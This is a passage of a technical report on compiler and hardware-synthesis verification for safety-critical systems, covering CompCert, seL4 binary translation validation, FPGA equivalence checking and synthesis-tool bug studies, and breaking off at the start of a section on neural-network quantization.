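In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah ran the same tests on CompCert as on ordinary compilers. They built Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the outputs. Each program printed a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority usually showed which.

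The comparison makes sense only if each program has exactly one correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Csmith has to avoid all of them or make the result independent of the choice. It does this through the way it constructs programs, by analysing the code as it generates it, and by adding run-time checks, for example around arithmetic that might overflow.

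Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others, and several of these compilers were in routine use for safety-critical embedded systems. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. The GCC shipped with one version of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison, treating 1 as greater than 255. The standard GCC of the same version did not have this bug. Ubuntu's copy was heavily patched, so a compiler's name and version number may not be enough to identify it.

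Csmith also found errors in CompCert's unproved parts that made the compiler silently produce incorrect code. The verified parts were much more reliable. Yang and colleagues, quoted in the CompCert manual, report that every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, where most optimization happens, and that CompCert had no such bugs. As of early 2011, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version after about six years of processor time.

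Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so these results do not cover those features. Failing to find bugs also does not prove that none exist. The comparison is still informative because Csmith found optimization bugs in every tested compiler that lacked a proof. CompCert's developers also learned where to extend the proof from the location of its bugs. According to the release history on the CompCert website, they added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015.

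### Speed and experience in nuclear power plants

Although CompCert can only use proved optimizations, Leroy and colleagues found that its code ran at least twice as fast on PowerPC and ARM processors as GCC's with optimization switched off. It was about 10% slower than GCC's at the first optimization level, 15% slower at the second and 20% slower at the third. The current manual gives similar figures for 64-bit ARM against a newer GCC. It reports weaker results for programs that do many matrix calculations, because CompCert does not optimize loops aggressively.

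For critical software, GCC without optimization is often the more relevant comparison, because developers of such software have commonly disabled optimization they did not trust. MTU Friedrichshafen did this for the control units of its diesel engines, which drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, these generators power the systems that control and cool the reactor core.

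*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes how MTU replaced its conventional compiler with CompCert. MTU had to evaluate each new bug found in the old compiler and sometimes change its code or review checklists. After the switch, the calculated worst-case processor load fell by about 28%, and worst-case stack use by around 40%. Most of the speed gain came from better use of memory, because MTU could now let the compiler optimize. The figures therefore measure the benefit of being able to trust the compiler's optimizations, and would probably have been less favourable in a comparison with GCC with optimization turned on.

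MTU used Astrée, an analyser that can prove the absence of undefined behaviour in C programs, to meet the theorem's main condition. Because the theorem does not cover time or memory use, MTU calculated upper bounds for both with other tools. CompCert did not support the old compiler's special treatment of interrupt routines, which respond to hardware events, so programmers had to write part of that mechanism by hand in assembly language, which the proof does not cover. The paper comes from MTU, CompCert's developers and AbsInt, which sells CompCert and the analysis tools, so it is not an independent assessment.

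Framatome, which builds reactor protection systems, has used CompCert since version 4.5 of its TELEPERM XS platform. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) explains that engineers draw the control logic as diagrams of connected blocks, and a program generates C code from them. A separate program then checks that the code contains the same blocks and connections as the diagram, and that it calls each block before any block that needs its output. Framatome requires that this checker share no source code with the generator, because a fault common to both could hide an error. CompCert compiles the code only if the check succeeds.

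The generated code may contain thousands of consecutive assignments that each copy a few bytes. Kreckel and Bérard report in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* that CompCert's machine code for this pattern was about twice as large and twice as slow as GCC's. CompCert treated each copy as a single operation that no optimization could change, and unproved code expanded it into instructions at the end of compilation.

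Bérard and Kreckel added an optimization that merges neighbouring copies and moves the data in larger pieces. A checker with its own correctness proof examines every result of the unproved search for copies to merge, so a mistake in the search cannot lead to wrong code. They also replaced the unproved expansion with a simpler, proved one. On code and hardware from a reactor protection system, the affected sections became 1.9 times smaller and faster, about equal to GCC's. The change also shrinks the trusted computing base, which is unusual for an optimization. Bérard and Kreckel describe it as ongoing work on a research version of CompCert, so it may not be in the compiler that Framatome ships.

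Similar evidence is now accepted in aviation. The CompCert project announced in March 2026 that the compiler had qualified for use on a new computer for ATR 42 and 72 airliners. The project says this was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler.

### What remains outside the proof

CompCert's proof leaves out some of the compiler's own steps, as well as the linker, the preprocessor and the C library, which Sandia lists as gaps. According to the manual, about 10% of the compiler's algorithms are unverified, including assembling and linking. Preprocessing remains unverified partly because nobody has written a mathematical specification for it, so there is no theorem to prove.

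| Stage or component | Covered by CompCert's proof? | Other evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor | No | Test suite, rules that allow only simple macros |
| Parser | Yes | |
| Simplification of the parsed C code | Mostly no | Test suite, inspection of the simplified code |
| Optimization and generation of abstract assembly code | Yes | |
| Expansion into final assembly text | No | Testing, Framatome's proved memory copies |
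| Assembler and linker | No | Valex |
| C library | No | Review and testing |
| Processor | No | Separate hardware verification |

AbsInt's Valex checks the output of the assembler and linker after each build. CompCert saves its internal version of the assembly code, and Valex disassembles the finished binary and compares the two. It looks for every function that CompCert compiled and did not optimize away, and checks that the instructions match. It also checks that each variable has the right size and initial value, and that each name refers to the same address wherever it occurs. Valex should therefore detect when the linker has dropped a function or mixed up two variables. Valex has not itself been proved correct, but an error would go unnoticed only if it affected both the linker and Valex in compatible ways.

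As of 2018, Valex could check only PowerPC binaries. Sandia's next-generation processor uses the RISC-V instruction set, and CompCert can generate code for it. Unless AbsInt has extended Valex since then, Sandia would need another way to check linking for that processor.

Monniaux and Boulmé examine the less obvious parts of the trusted computing base, beginning with the definitions of C and assembly language. If CompCert's definition of a processor instruction is wrong, the proof does not apply to the real processor. CompCert includes an interpreter that runs C programs according to its definition of C, so engineers can test that definition on programs with known results. Monniaux and Boulmé also discuss risks in how CompCert's proved code calls external algorithms.

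The appendix to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) adds three components to those that must be trusted: Coq's logic, Coq's translation of CompCert into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler that builds the result, which is not itself verified. Leroy and colleagues experimented with running CompCert inside Coq, without OCaml. This is much slower, but developers could use it to double-check selected builds.

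The appendix also mentions calling conventions, the rules by which one function passes data to another. Code compiled by CompCert must follow the same conventions as any library built with another compiler. If the conventions differ, a program can fail even though both compilers translated their parts correctly. A small controller with custom firmware may need few such libraries, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

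CompCert's trusted computing base can shrink. In 2021, for example, its developers moved the handling of bit fields, which pack several small values into one word of memory, from unproved code into the verified part. Each change like this leaves Sandia less to check by testing and review.

The proof also offers some protection against sabotage, which worries the Air Force as much as accidental bugs do. Building CompCert from its public source code also re-checks the proof. If an attacker had altered a verified pass so that it no longer preserved semantics, the build should fail, provided that the theorem and its definitions were intact. Installing a precompiled copy skips this check, so a weapon developer would still have to control where the copy came from.

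## The seL4 kernel: checking the output of an ordinary compiler

The best-documented use of translation validation, which checks a compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct, is on the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and leaves almost everything else, including most device drivers, to ordinary programs. seL4 has about 9,500 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. A proof of more than 200,000 lines, written for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, shows that the C code meets an abstract specification.

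In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) extended that result to a binary of 11,736 instructions produced by GCC, an ordinary compiler. They proved that the binary refines the C code, in the same sense of refinement as in Sandia's chain. According to a talk on the work by Sewell and colleagues, the original proof had assumed that GCC, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were correct.

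Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation in 1998 as a practical substitute for compiler verification. They demonstrated it on a single program, translated into C from the control language Signal, according to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026). In 2000, George Necula applied the idea to GCC, comparing programs before and after optimization. Both efforts aimed at better compilers, whereas Sewell and Myreen (2013), in *Translation Validation for seL4*, wanted a result only for one system and its proof. They did not care how much of C or how many of GCC's optimizations the method could handle.

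### Two models of C

Sewell and colleagues compiled seL4 with CompCert, an existing verified compiler, but found the result unsatisfactory because CompCert's theorem and the seL4 proof rest on separate definitions of C. CompCert's developers wrote their definition in Coq, while the seL4 proof uses one that Michael Norrish's C parser generates in Isabelle/HOL. If the two definitions differ on some construct, CompCert can compile it correctly by its own definition and still produce a binary that violates the seL4 specification. The risk is greatest where a kernel deliberately breaks the C standard, as operating systems must to manage memory and hardware.

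Proving that the two definitions agree would be difficult because the logics of Coq and Isabelle/HOL are not directly compatible. The Isabelle/HOL model also turns each C program directly into logical formulas, so an equivalence proof would cover only one program at a time, which is no more general than checking the binary itself. Sandia avoids this mismatch by using the Verified Software Toolchain.

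Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, lists slower code as another reason, alongside the mismatch. In the comments on his blog post *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (microkerneldude, 2021), the seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser wrote that CompCert optimizes systems code much less well than GCC and that industry prefers GCC. He also cited the front-end bugs that Csmith had found, but a reader replied that this evidence was out of date.

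Validation checks GCC's output against the model of C used in the seL4 proof, so neither GCC nor the model has to follow the C standard correctly.

### Putting both programs in the same form

Sewell and colleagues convert the C code and the binary into graphs in a common, simple language. A node can update a variable, branch to one of two paths or call a function. Every path through a function ends at Ret, a normal return, or at Err, which marks a violation of C's rules.

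On the C side, the conversion replaces loops and "if" statements with edges between nodes, and pointers with 32-bit numbers. It also adds a test wherever C has a rule that the machine lacks, such as the rule against reading through a null pointer. A failed test leads to Err. The existing source proof shows that seL4 never fails these tests, so the validator can assume that the C program never reaches Err. A further proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that the graph refines the original model of the C code.

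The validator assumes that the C code obeys C's rules, so it would have accepted GCC's deletion of the null-pointer check in the Linux driver. The fault would have been found during the source proof, because nobody could have shown that the pointer is never null.

On the binary side, a decompiler turns machine code into mathematical functions. It relies on a formal model of the ARM processor from Cambridge, which describes every instruction in versions 4 to 7 of the architecture and which its developers tested extensively against real chips. Sewell and colleagues illustrate the process with a function that averages two numbers:

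```c
uint avg (uint i, uint j) {
    return (i + j) / 2;
}
```

GCC produces three instructions:

```
add r0, r1, r0     add r1 to r0
lsr r0, r0, #1     shift r0 right by one bit
bx  lr             return to the caller
```

From these, the decompiler extracts the function

avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1

where >>> shifts a binary number to the right, and a shift by one place halves it. The decompiler also proves, in the proof assistant HOL4, that running the three instructions has exactly this effect according to the ARM model. A bug in the decompiler should therefore cause a failed proof, not a false one.

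Real functions are harder because GCC keeps some values on the stack, while the C model treats local variables as separate from memory. Sewell and colleagues extended the decompiler to recognize which instructions use the stack. This method works partly because Norrish's parser forbids taking the address of a local variable. It also depends on the code GCC tends to generate, so the team had to adjust it each time they changed GCC versions.

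### Searching for a counterexample

The validator compares the two graphs one function at a time, using SMT solvers. An SMT solver takes a formula about numbers, memory and logic and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. The validator describes what a mismatch would look like:

*The inputs are equal and the C function does not reach Err, but the outputs differ or the machine code reaches Err.*

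If no values satisfy this description, the machine code refines the C function. For avg, the solver searches for numbers i and j for which (i + j) / 2 differs from (j + i) >>> 1. There are none, so the two versions agree on every pair of inputs.

The C code and the machine code match even where the function is wrong. If i and j are both 2^31, their sum is too large for 32 bits and wraps round to 0, so both versions return 0 as the average, a mistake that only the source proof could reveal.

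When one function calls another, the validator assumes that the C and machine-code versions of the called function give the same results for the same inputs, and checks that function separately. This keeps each solver problem fairly small.

Loops need more work because a formula of this kind describes only a fixed number of steps. If a C loop runs four times, the solver can prove that a fifth pass never starts, and the validator then treats the loop as four copies of its body. For a loop with no fixed limit, the validator looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the machine-code loop that the two programs reach in step. It also needs a relation P between their variables at those points, for example that a certain register holds the value of a certain C variable. The claim to prove is:

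I(k) is the claim that if the machine code reaches its point for the kth time, then the C code also reaches its point for the kth time and P holds.

The validator proves I(1) to I(n) directly for some small n. It then proves that any n consecutive cases imply the next, so the claim holds for every k. For 33 of the 43 loops, the first candidate that passed an early check also passed the induction proof. The other ten took an average of 15 attempts, and one took 84. A bad candidate only adds time, because its induction proof fails.

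### What the proof covered

Sewell and colleagues ran the validator on seL4 at GCC's first and second optimization levels. The second is the usual setting for high performance.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of C and machine-code functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not attempted: direct hardware operations | 21 | 13 |
| Not attempted: hardware operations merged into other functions | 2 | 47 |
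| Not attempted: nested loops | 3 | 2 |
| Time spent on proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the proof covers all the C code that the source proof covered. The source proof did not verify the 21 hardware functions. The three functions with nested loops run only at startup, and the remaining two belong to an optional shortcut for common operations.

At optimization level 2, GCC merges many more functions into their callers, which spreads the hardware operations through the kernel. Most of the 18 failures came from loops that GCC had restructured. If GCC moves a write to memory from inside a loop to after it, there may be no point at which the two programs have matching states. Such a failure leaves the function without a proof, but it is not evidence of a miscompilation. Staying at level 1 makes seL4's system calls 15–20% slower.

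Sewell and colleagues found no miscompilations. seL4's developers had already worked around the compiler defects they knew of by rearranging code, choosing suitable GCC versions and turning off certain options. But the validator exposed small mismatches between GCC and the C model. For example, C lets a compiler assume that a program never uses the same memory address for two incompatible types of data. GCC relies on this rule, but the seL4 proof had not covered it, and the kernel breaks it when it reuses memory for a new kind of object. The researchers added the rule to the C model's tests, with an exception for the function that clears memory.

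The researchers also had to change the kernel. GCC was storing some values in fewer bytes than the C model used, which left unused gaps in data structures, so they specified 32-bit types. They rewrote two functions that the validator could not handle.

The result still depends on unproved software. Sewell and colleagues did not prove that their conversion of the decompiled functions into graphs was correct, and their proof covers the binary file but not the program that loads it into memory. The proof also assumes that the solvers are correct, although one of them returned an unsound result during the experiments, according to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*. A follow-up, *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014), set out to repeat the checks with more dependable tools, starting with a formal account of the proof rules.

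Experience with seL4 suggests that the compiler's output is worth checking. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in the verified C code since 2009. In that time, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code or assumption, including assumptions about the compiler.

### Which seL4 binaries have a proof

Heiser announced in a May 2021 post that the binary proof had been extended to 64-bit RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof. The solvers' search space grows exponentially with the size of the machine's numbers, so moving from 32 to 64 bits required new work on the toolchain. Matthew Brecknell, Zoltan Kocsis and others did this work, according to *Proving compilation correctness*, an account by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proofs.

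However, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness for only one configuration as of May 2026, a 32-bit ARM board called the Sabre Lite. The RISC-V entry includes functional correctness and security proofs but not binary correctness, probably because both seL4 and GCC have changed since 2021. Spinale, whose work on the toolchain is funded by the seL4 Foundation, said in September 2025 that it needed updating for both. He was also rewriting it, and the proof checker was complete but the proof search was not. Full support for level 2 and for 64-bit ARM remained a goal. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) lists a poster by Spinale on the continuing work.

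The distinction between configurations matters for seL4's best-known military demonstration. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Security testers started with control of a Linux virtual machine on board and could not break out of it to interfere with the rest of the system.

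That demonstration tested the isolation between programs, and the evidence for that isolation probably did not include the binary proof. Running Linux in a virtual machine usually requires a processor's hypervisor mode, and the seL4 Foundation does not list binary correctness for any configuration that uses this mode. Unless the helicopter was set up differently, its engineers were relying on the compiler to translate the kernel correctly.

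### Bounded checks with Alive2

Alive2, which Nuno Lopes and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses SMT solvers to find bugs in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and other compilers. It compares LLVM's internal version of a function before and after an optimization. Its developers ran it on LLVM's test suite and found dozens of previously unknown bugs. Compiler developers can use it routinely because it needs no changes to the compiler and no proof about the source code.

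Alive2 handles loops by unrolling them up to a chosen limit. With a limit of eight passes, it would report no error in an optimization that processes eight array elements at a time and mishandles the ninth. Alive2 assumes that loops stop within the limit, so a successful check rules out bugs only up to that point. The seL4 validator also unrolls some loops, but only after proving that they cannot run any longer. Alive2 also checks LLVM's intermediate code, before LLVM generates the machine code, so it cannot by itself show that a binary is correct.

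Researchers are trying to remove such limits with language models. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, in which a language model writes proofs and Lean, a proof assistant, checks them. Lean should reject a proof if the model has made a mistake in it. Trivet can validate some transformations that Alive2 cannot handle in practice, but it supports only loop-free code and a restricted class of code with loops.

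### Validation compared with a verified compiler

The computing time matters little to a team that rarely releases software. A full run of the decompiler added six to eight hours to the 59 minutes of proofs at level 1, which is short compared with an independent review of weapon software. Keeping the validator working is a bigger burden, because a seL4 developer who upgrades GCC may have to repair the validator first.

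The freedom to use any compiler is also limited in practice. Sewell (2017), in *Translation validation for verified, efficient and timely operating systems*, argues that the method can validate many complex transformations without dealing with each one separately. That is true of much ordinary optimization, but the level 2 results show that validation can fail when the compiler restructures loops. A project that needs a proof of the whole program has to choose compiler settings whose output the validator can check.

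CompCert is stronger on hardware access because its theorem covers reads and writes of volatile variables, which Sewell and colleagues left out. The omission is tolerable in a microkernel, which leaves most devices to other programs. But a weapon controller's main job is to read inputs and send signals, so the same gap would affect some of its most important code.

The seL4 validator checks the finished binary, so it covers assembly and linking, which CompCert's proof does not. This could help Sandia with its RISC-V processor, although Sandia's engineers would have to adapt the tools to their own model of C.

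Unlike the Air Force's comparison of two builds, validation can also detect a compromise present in every copy of the compiler. The seL4 validator compares the binary with the meaning of the source code, so it should fail on any covered function whose behaviour the compiler has changed. A project could use both methods, and Sewell and colleagues had begun experimenting with decompiling CompCert's output.

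## From hardware description to chip: checking synthesis

Some weapon functions run in circuitry, where a synthesis program takes the place of a compiler. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *More-reliable Methods of Verification for FPGA-based Digital Systems*, the updated electronics in nuclear weapon life-extension programs commonly rely on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Sandia warns that engineers may introduce unintended vulnerabilities when they configure the chips with the vendor's tools.

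### From description to programming file

Consider an interlock, a circuit that gives permission only when two separate conditions hold. In Verilog, a widely used hardware description language, it takes one line:

```verilog
assign permit = a & b;
```

Synthesis turns this line into a netlist with a single AND gate. In a larger design, the synthesis program also simplifies the logic, for example by removing a gate whose output never changes.

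Technology mapping then replaces the generic gates with parts the target chip contains. Most logic in an FPGA sits in lookup tables, small memories that store one output for each combination of inputs. The interlock needs a table with four entries: 0, 0, 0 and 1.

Place and route gives each part a position on the chip and chooses the wires that connect the parts. For an FPGA, a final program encodes the result as a programming file, called a bitstream.

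Place and route can also change the logic. *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines* (Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson, 2026) explains that AMD's Vivado, a widely used FPGA toolchain, copies some parts of the design, merges lookup tables and replaces signals with constants at this stage. By then engineers have finished most of their verification, and the output is too large and low-level for them to inspect by hand.

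### Checking the interlock

Logic equivalence checking is the chip designer's form of translation validation. For circuits without memory, it has four steps:

1. Feed the same inputs to both circuits.
2. Connect each pair of matching outputs to an XOR gate, which produces 1 exactly when its two inputs differ.
3. Write the combined circuit as a logical formula, and ask a SAT solver for inputs that make any XOR gate produce 1. A SAT solver searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula.
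4. If the solver proves that there are none, the circuits are equivalent. If it finds some, they are a counterexample that an engineer can replay in a simulator.

Suppose one synthesis program correctly builds the interlock from a NAND gate followed by an inverter. Another wrongly concludes that `b` is always 1, removes it, and connects `permit` directly to `a`.

| a | b | Source | Correct netlist | XOR with source | Faulty netlist | XOR with source |
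|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the correct netlist, the solver proves that the XOR gate never produces 1. For the faulty one, the formula simplifies to

(a AND b) XOR a = a AND (NOT b)

and the solver returns a = 1, b = 0. In that case, the circuit gives permission although only one condition holds, which is exactly what the interlock should prevent. An engineer who tested the chip only with both signals off and both signals on would not notice.

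An engineer could try all four cases here, but larger circuits have too many input combinations for that. A solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once. Checkers also look for matching signals inside the two circuits so they can compare small pieces separately. Even so, some circuits take too long to check.

### Circuits with memory

Most useful circuits contain registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next. If both circuits have the same registers, the checker can still compare them as if they had no memory. It assumes that matching registers hold equal values, then proves that the outputs and the next register values are also equal. If the registers also start equal, the circuits agree in every later cycle.

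Retiming breaks this match by moving registers across gates, usually to allow a faster clock. Suppose the interlock stores a and b in registers ra and rb, then combines them with an AND gate. A synthesis program might combine the signals first and store the result in a single register r. The two versions behave identically if r always equals ra AND rb, but the checker has to find and prove this relation. If ra and rb start at 0 but r starts at 1, the relation fails at power-up and the retimed interlock gives permission for one cycle when the original would not.

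State re-encoding changes how a circuit represents its states. A controller with four states can number them in two registers, or use four registers with exactly one set to 1 at a time. Four registers can hold 16 patterns, of which 12 should never occur. A checker that doesn't exclude those 12 may report a difference that starts from one of them. The check needs a mapping between the two encodings and a proof that the controller never reaches the 12 unused patterns.

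Without that information, the checker may have to explore every reachable state. Hu, in *Exploring Formal Verification Methodology for FPGA-based Digital Systems*, found that the model checker NuSMV struggled with this even for small memories. A memory of 38 16-bit words has about 10^183 possible states. In later work at Sandia, Hu split the problem into many small ones, which kept the running time fairly stable, but she still had to prove that the split was valid.

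Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by turning off retiming and re-encoding, though the circuit will be somewhat slower or larger. They need to check the settings of every tool, because Vivado can also retime a circuit during place and route.

### What the Air Force requires

The Department of the Air Force sets separate rules for programmable devices and custom chips. Clause 10.4.3 of its software manual requires the independent reviewers to verify that a device's programming file matches the hardware description. The Air Force accepts as evidence documentation showing that the developers checked the match, for example by "using netlist equivalency prior to the programming file".

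The example covers less than the requirement. An equivalence check on the netlist is done before the programming file is written, so it cannot detect an error made in writing that file. If the developers ran the check before place and route, it also misses any logic changed during that step. They could repeat the check after place and route, which would leave only the writing of the programming file unchecked.

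Other clauses protect the file after the tools produce it. The weapon system must check for unauthorized changes each time it loads the file, unless the developers permanently fused the logic into the device. There must be a way to verify the contents of fused devices during manufacture. The Air Force places few restrictions on an FPGA's configuration memory, reasoning that an incorrect configuration generally makes the device inoperable. That is plausible for random damage, but a synthesis bug can produce a valid configuration that runs normally with the wrong logic.

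For custom chips, clause 10.5.2 requires reviewers to verify that the production chip is logically equivalent to the source code. This is demanding because equivalence checkers compare design files, and the manufacturer could still make a different circuit. The Air Force advises developers and reviewers to use "more sophisticated" methods to make sure that nobody has added logic after the developer sent off the fabrication data, but it does not name any. Reviewers would presumably have to examine or test the physical chip.

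### Verifying the design at Sandia and AWE

An equivalence check also depends on the source being correct. Morris Wright and colleagues report that Sandia checks all possible behaviours of its RISC-V processor and the AXI bus, which carries data between parts of the chip, against full specifications written in Verilog. Much of the effort goes into ensuring that the specifications are complete and free of bugs. A special-purpose foundry makes the chips with fairly large features to resist radiation, which keeps their clock speed low.

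The evidence for the chip's other parts is weaker. Sandia had not yet built a chain of proofs for them like the one for its C code. Instead, analysts translate the system specification by hand into assertions, which they check against the design by model checking or random testing. They do this before synthesis, so Sandia needs separate evidence about the netlist.

The UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) has explored deriving the hardware from a specification written in B. In this method, developers describe a system's state and operations, then add detail in steps that they prove correct. A B specification defines what each operation does, but a controller must also run the operations in a suitable order. Ifill and Schneider (2007), in *A Step Towards Refining and Translating B Control Annotations to Handel-C*, let designers annotate each operation with what may follow it. The designers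 must then prove the annotations consistent with the specification. A controller that follows these annotations cannot drive the system into undefined behaviour.

The last step translates the specification and its controller into Handel-C, a C-like language for describing hardware. Schneider, Treharne and colleagues (2008) chose it because it can express both stored state and communication between parallel processes (*Experiments in Translating CSP‖B to Handel-C*). AWE supported the three-year project at the University of Surrey and gave technical input (project slides, *Experiments in translating CSP||B into Handel-C*).

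*CSP / FDR2 to Handel-C translation*, a report adapted from a study for AWE, follows a similar order in its example of a pipelined processor. It refines a specification, proves the refinement and then converts the result to Handel-C, so the proofs apply to the design before conversion. Ifill and Schneider only sketched their own translation informally, and a Handel-C compiler and the usual hardware tools still have to turn the result into a circuit.

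### Bugs in synthesis tools

Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthesis tools are as reliable as hardware proofs assume. Their program Verismith generates random Verilog designs with exactly one correct behaviour, much as Csmith does for C. It synthesizes each design, checks whether the resulting netlist is equivalent to the original, and shrinks any failing design to a small example.

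| Tool | Random designs | Designs with a wrong netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 (27.1%) |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 (2.3%) |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 (2.4%) |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 (1.1%) |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 (39.5%) |

One bug can cause many failures, so the percentages do not rank the tools by number of bugs. All 17 failures in Quartus Prime Lite came from one function that converts numbers to signed form. Herklotz and Wickerson reported seven distinct cases of wrong output, four in Yosys and three in Vivado, and the developers confirmed them all. In one Vivado case, the circuit should have copied only the lowest bit of a two-bit input, but Vivado's netlist also let the other bit through.

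Newer versions of Vivado were not always safer. Herklotz and Wickerson ran designs through four versions, and 15 designs failed in all four, but the largest group of failing designs began to fail only in the newest. This supports the Air Force's advice to review software again after a toolchain change.

The equivalence check used Yosys to read the Verilog source, so if Yosys misread a design in the same way during synthesis and checking, the two versions would match despite the error. Framatome's rule that its checker and code generator share no source code guards against this kind of error.

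High-level synthesis tools start from a program in a language such as C and translate it into a hardware description. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools* (2021), Herklotz, Du and colleagues gave 6,700 random C programs to four such tools and compared the results of simulating the hardware with those of the same programs compiled by GCC. Of these programs, 1,191 failed in at least one tool, and each tool generated at least one incorrect design. The team traced the failures to at least eight distinct bugs. Bambu, an open-source tool, failed on 918 programs, but on only 17 after its developers fixed one bug.

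Herklotz and colleagues also mention two tools with stronger safeguards against translation errors. Catapult C is designed to produce a netlist only if it can prove that the netlist matches the source program. Researchers have proved a Handel-C compiler at least partly correct, and such a proof could strengthen a route like AWE's.

Later testing has found more errors. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) reports 16 bugs found in three months, 12 of which developers confirmed. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) points out that such bugs can be hard to recognize because engineers may blame their own design when a chip fails.

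As far as they know, Cosgrove and colleagues were the first to test place and route directly. They ran 57,316 random netlists through Vivado 2024.2 and compared the circuits before and after this step. A SAT solver proved only 3,475 pairs equivalent within its time limit. Another 49,897 pairs were not proved equivalent but agreed in simulation on 100,000 random inputs. The circuits differed in 1,904 cases, and the researchers isolated two bugs.

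In one bug, Vivado changed a constant input from 1 to 0. In the other, it connected an output directly to one of the circuit's inputs, bypassing the logic that should have computed it, much like the faulty interlock. AMD fixed the first bug in version 2025.2 but had not confirmed the second when the paper appeared. Vivado's certification to two international safety standards did not rule out such errors.

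These random netlists differ from what synthesis tools normally produce, and the first bug involved a lookup table that changes its contents while running, which weapon developers would probably avoid. But the method compares only netlists, so it cannot detect a wire routed to the wrong place or an error in the programming file.

### Lutsig, a verified Verilog compiler

Lööw (2021), in *Lutsig*, presented a compiler that translates a subset of Verilog into netlists for one family of FPGAs. He proved most of it correct in the proof assistant HOL4. In simplified form, the theorem is:

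*If Lutsig compiles a circuit and both versions receive the same external inputs, then after any number of clock cycles the netlist's registers hold the same values as the Verilog variables, unless the Verilog program has run into an error.*

As with CompCert, users need separate evidence that the source program never runs into such an error. The guarantee covers the registers the user has told Lutsig to keep, since Lutsig may remove others that nothing reads.

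Lööw had to depart from the Verilog standard to make the theorem useful. Verilog has a value X, meaning "unknown". In simulation, an "if" statement whose condition is X takes the "else" branch. Synthesis tools usually treat X as "don't care" and may choose 1, which selects the other branch, so the chip can behave differently from the simulated source. In Lööw's version, a variable assigned X may become either 0 or 1. A proof about the source must then hold for both values, and the compiler can choose the one that gives the smaller circuit.

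Lööw chose to check the last part of technology mapping on each run rather than prove it correct in advance, because he expected a realistic optimizing mapper to be too slow inside HOL4. An unproved program groups gates and assigns each group to a lookup table. A SAT solver then proves that each table computes the same function as the gates it replaces, and HOL4 checks that proof, so a mistake by either the program or the solver should stop the process. This part of the mapping leaves the registers unchanged, which avoids the problems of retiming and re-encoding.

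Because all of this happens in one proof assistant, the proofs about the source, the compiler and the lookup tables can be combined without the risk of mismatched definitions that arose between CompCert and the seL4 proof.

Lutsig's main weakness is that it produces larger circuits than Vivado. For a small filter that averages recent inputs, Lutsig's circuit used 32 lookup tables and Vivado's used 29. For a short C program that another compiler had translated into Verilog, Lutsig's used 1,087 and Vivado's used 59. Lutsig also cannot yet handle designs made of several modules, so engineers would have to rewrite most existing Verilog before using it with Lutsig.

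The proof ends at the mapped netlist. An unverified program prints the netlist as Verilog text, and external tools then handle place and route, clocking and the programming file. Lööw used Vivado for these steps, so they depend on the kind of software in which Cosgrove and colleagues found bugs. He expected checking each run could work for these steps too, but had not investigated it in detail.

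## Quantization: a network changed after it was analysed

Quantization changes a neural network's function on purpose, usually by turning its numbers into small integers. Engineers therefore cannot treat every change in behaviour as an error, as they can when checking a compiler or a synthesis tool. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) reports that Tesla's self-driving chip stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers. If developers analysed the network before quantizing it, their results describe a different function from the one the chip computes.

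### Scale, zero point, rounding and clipping

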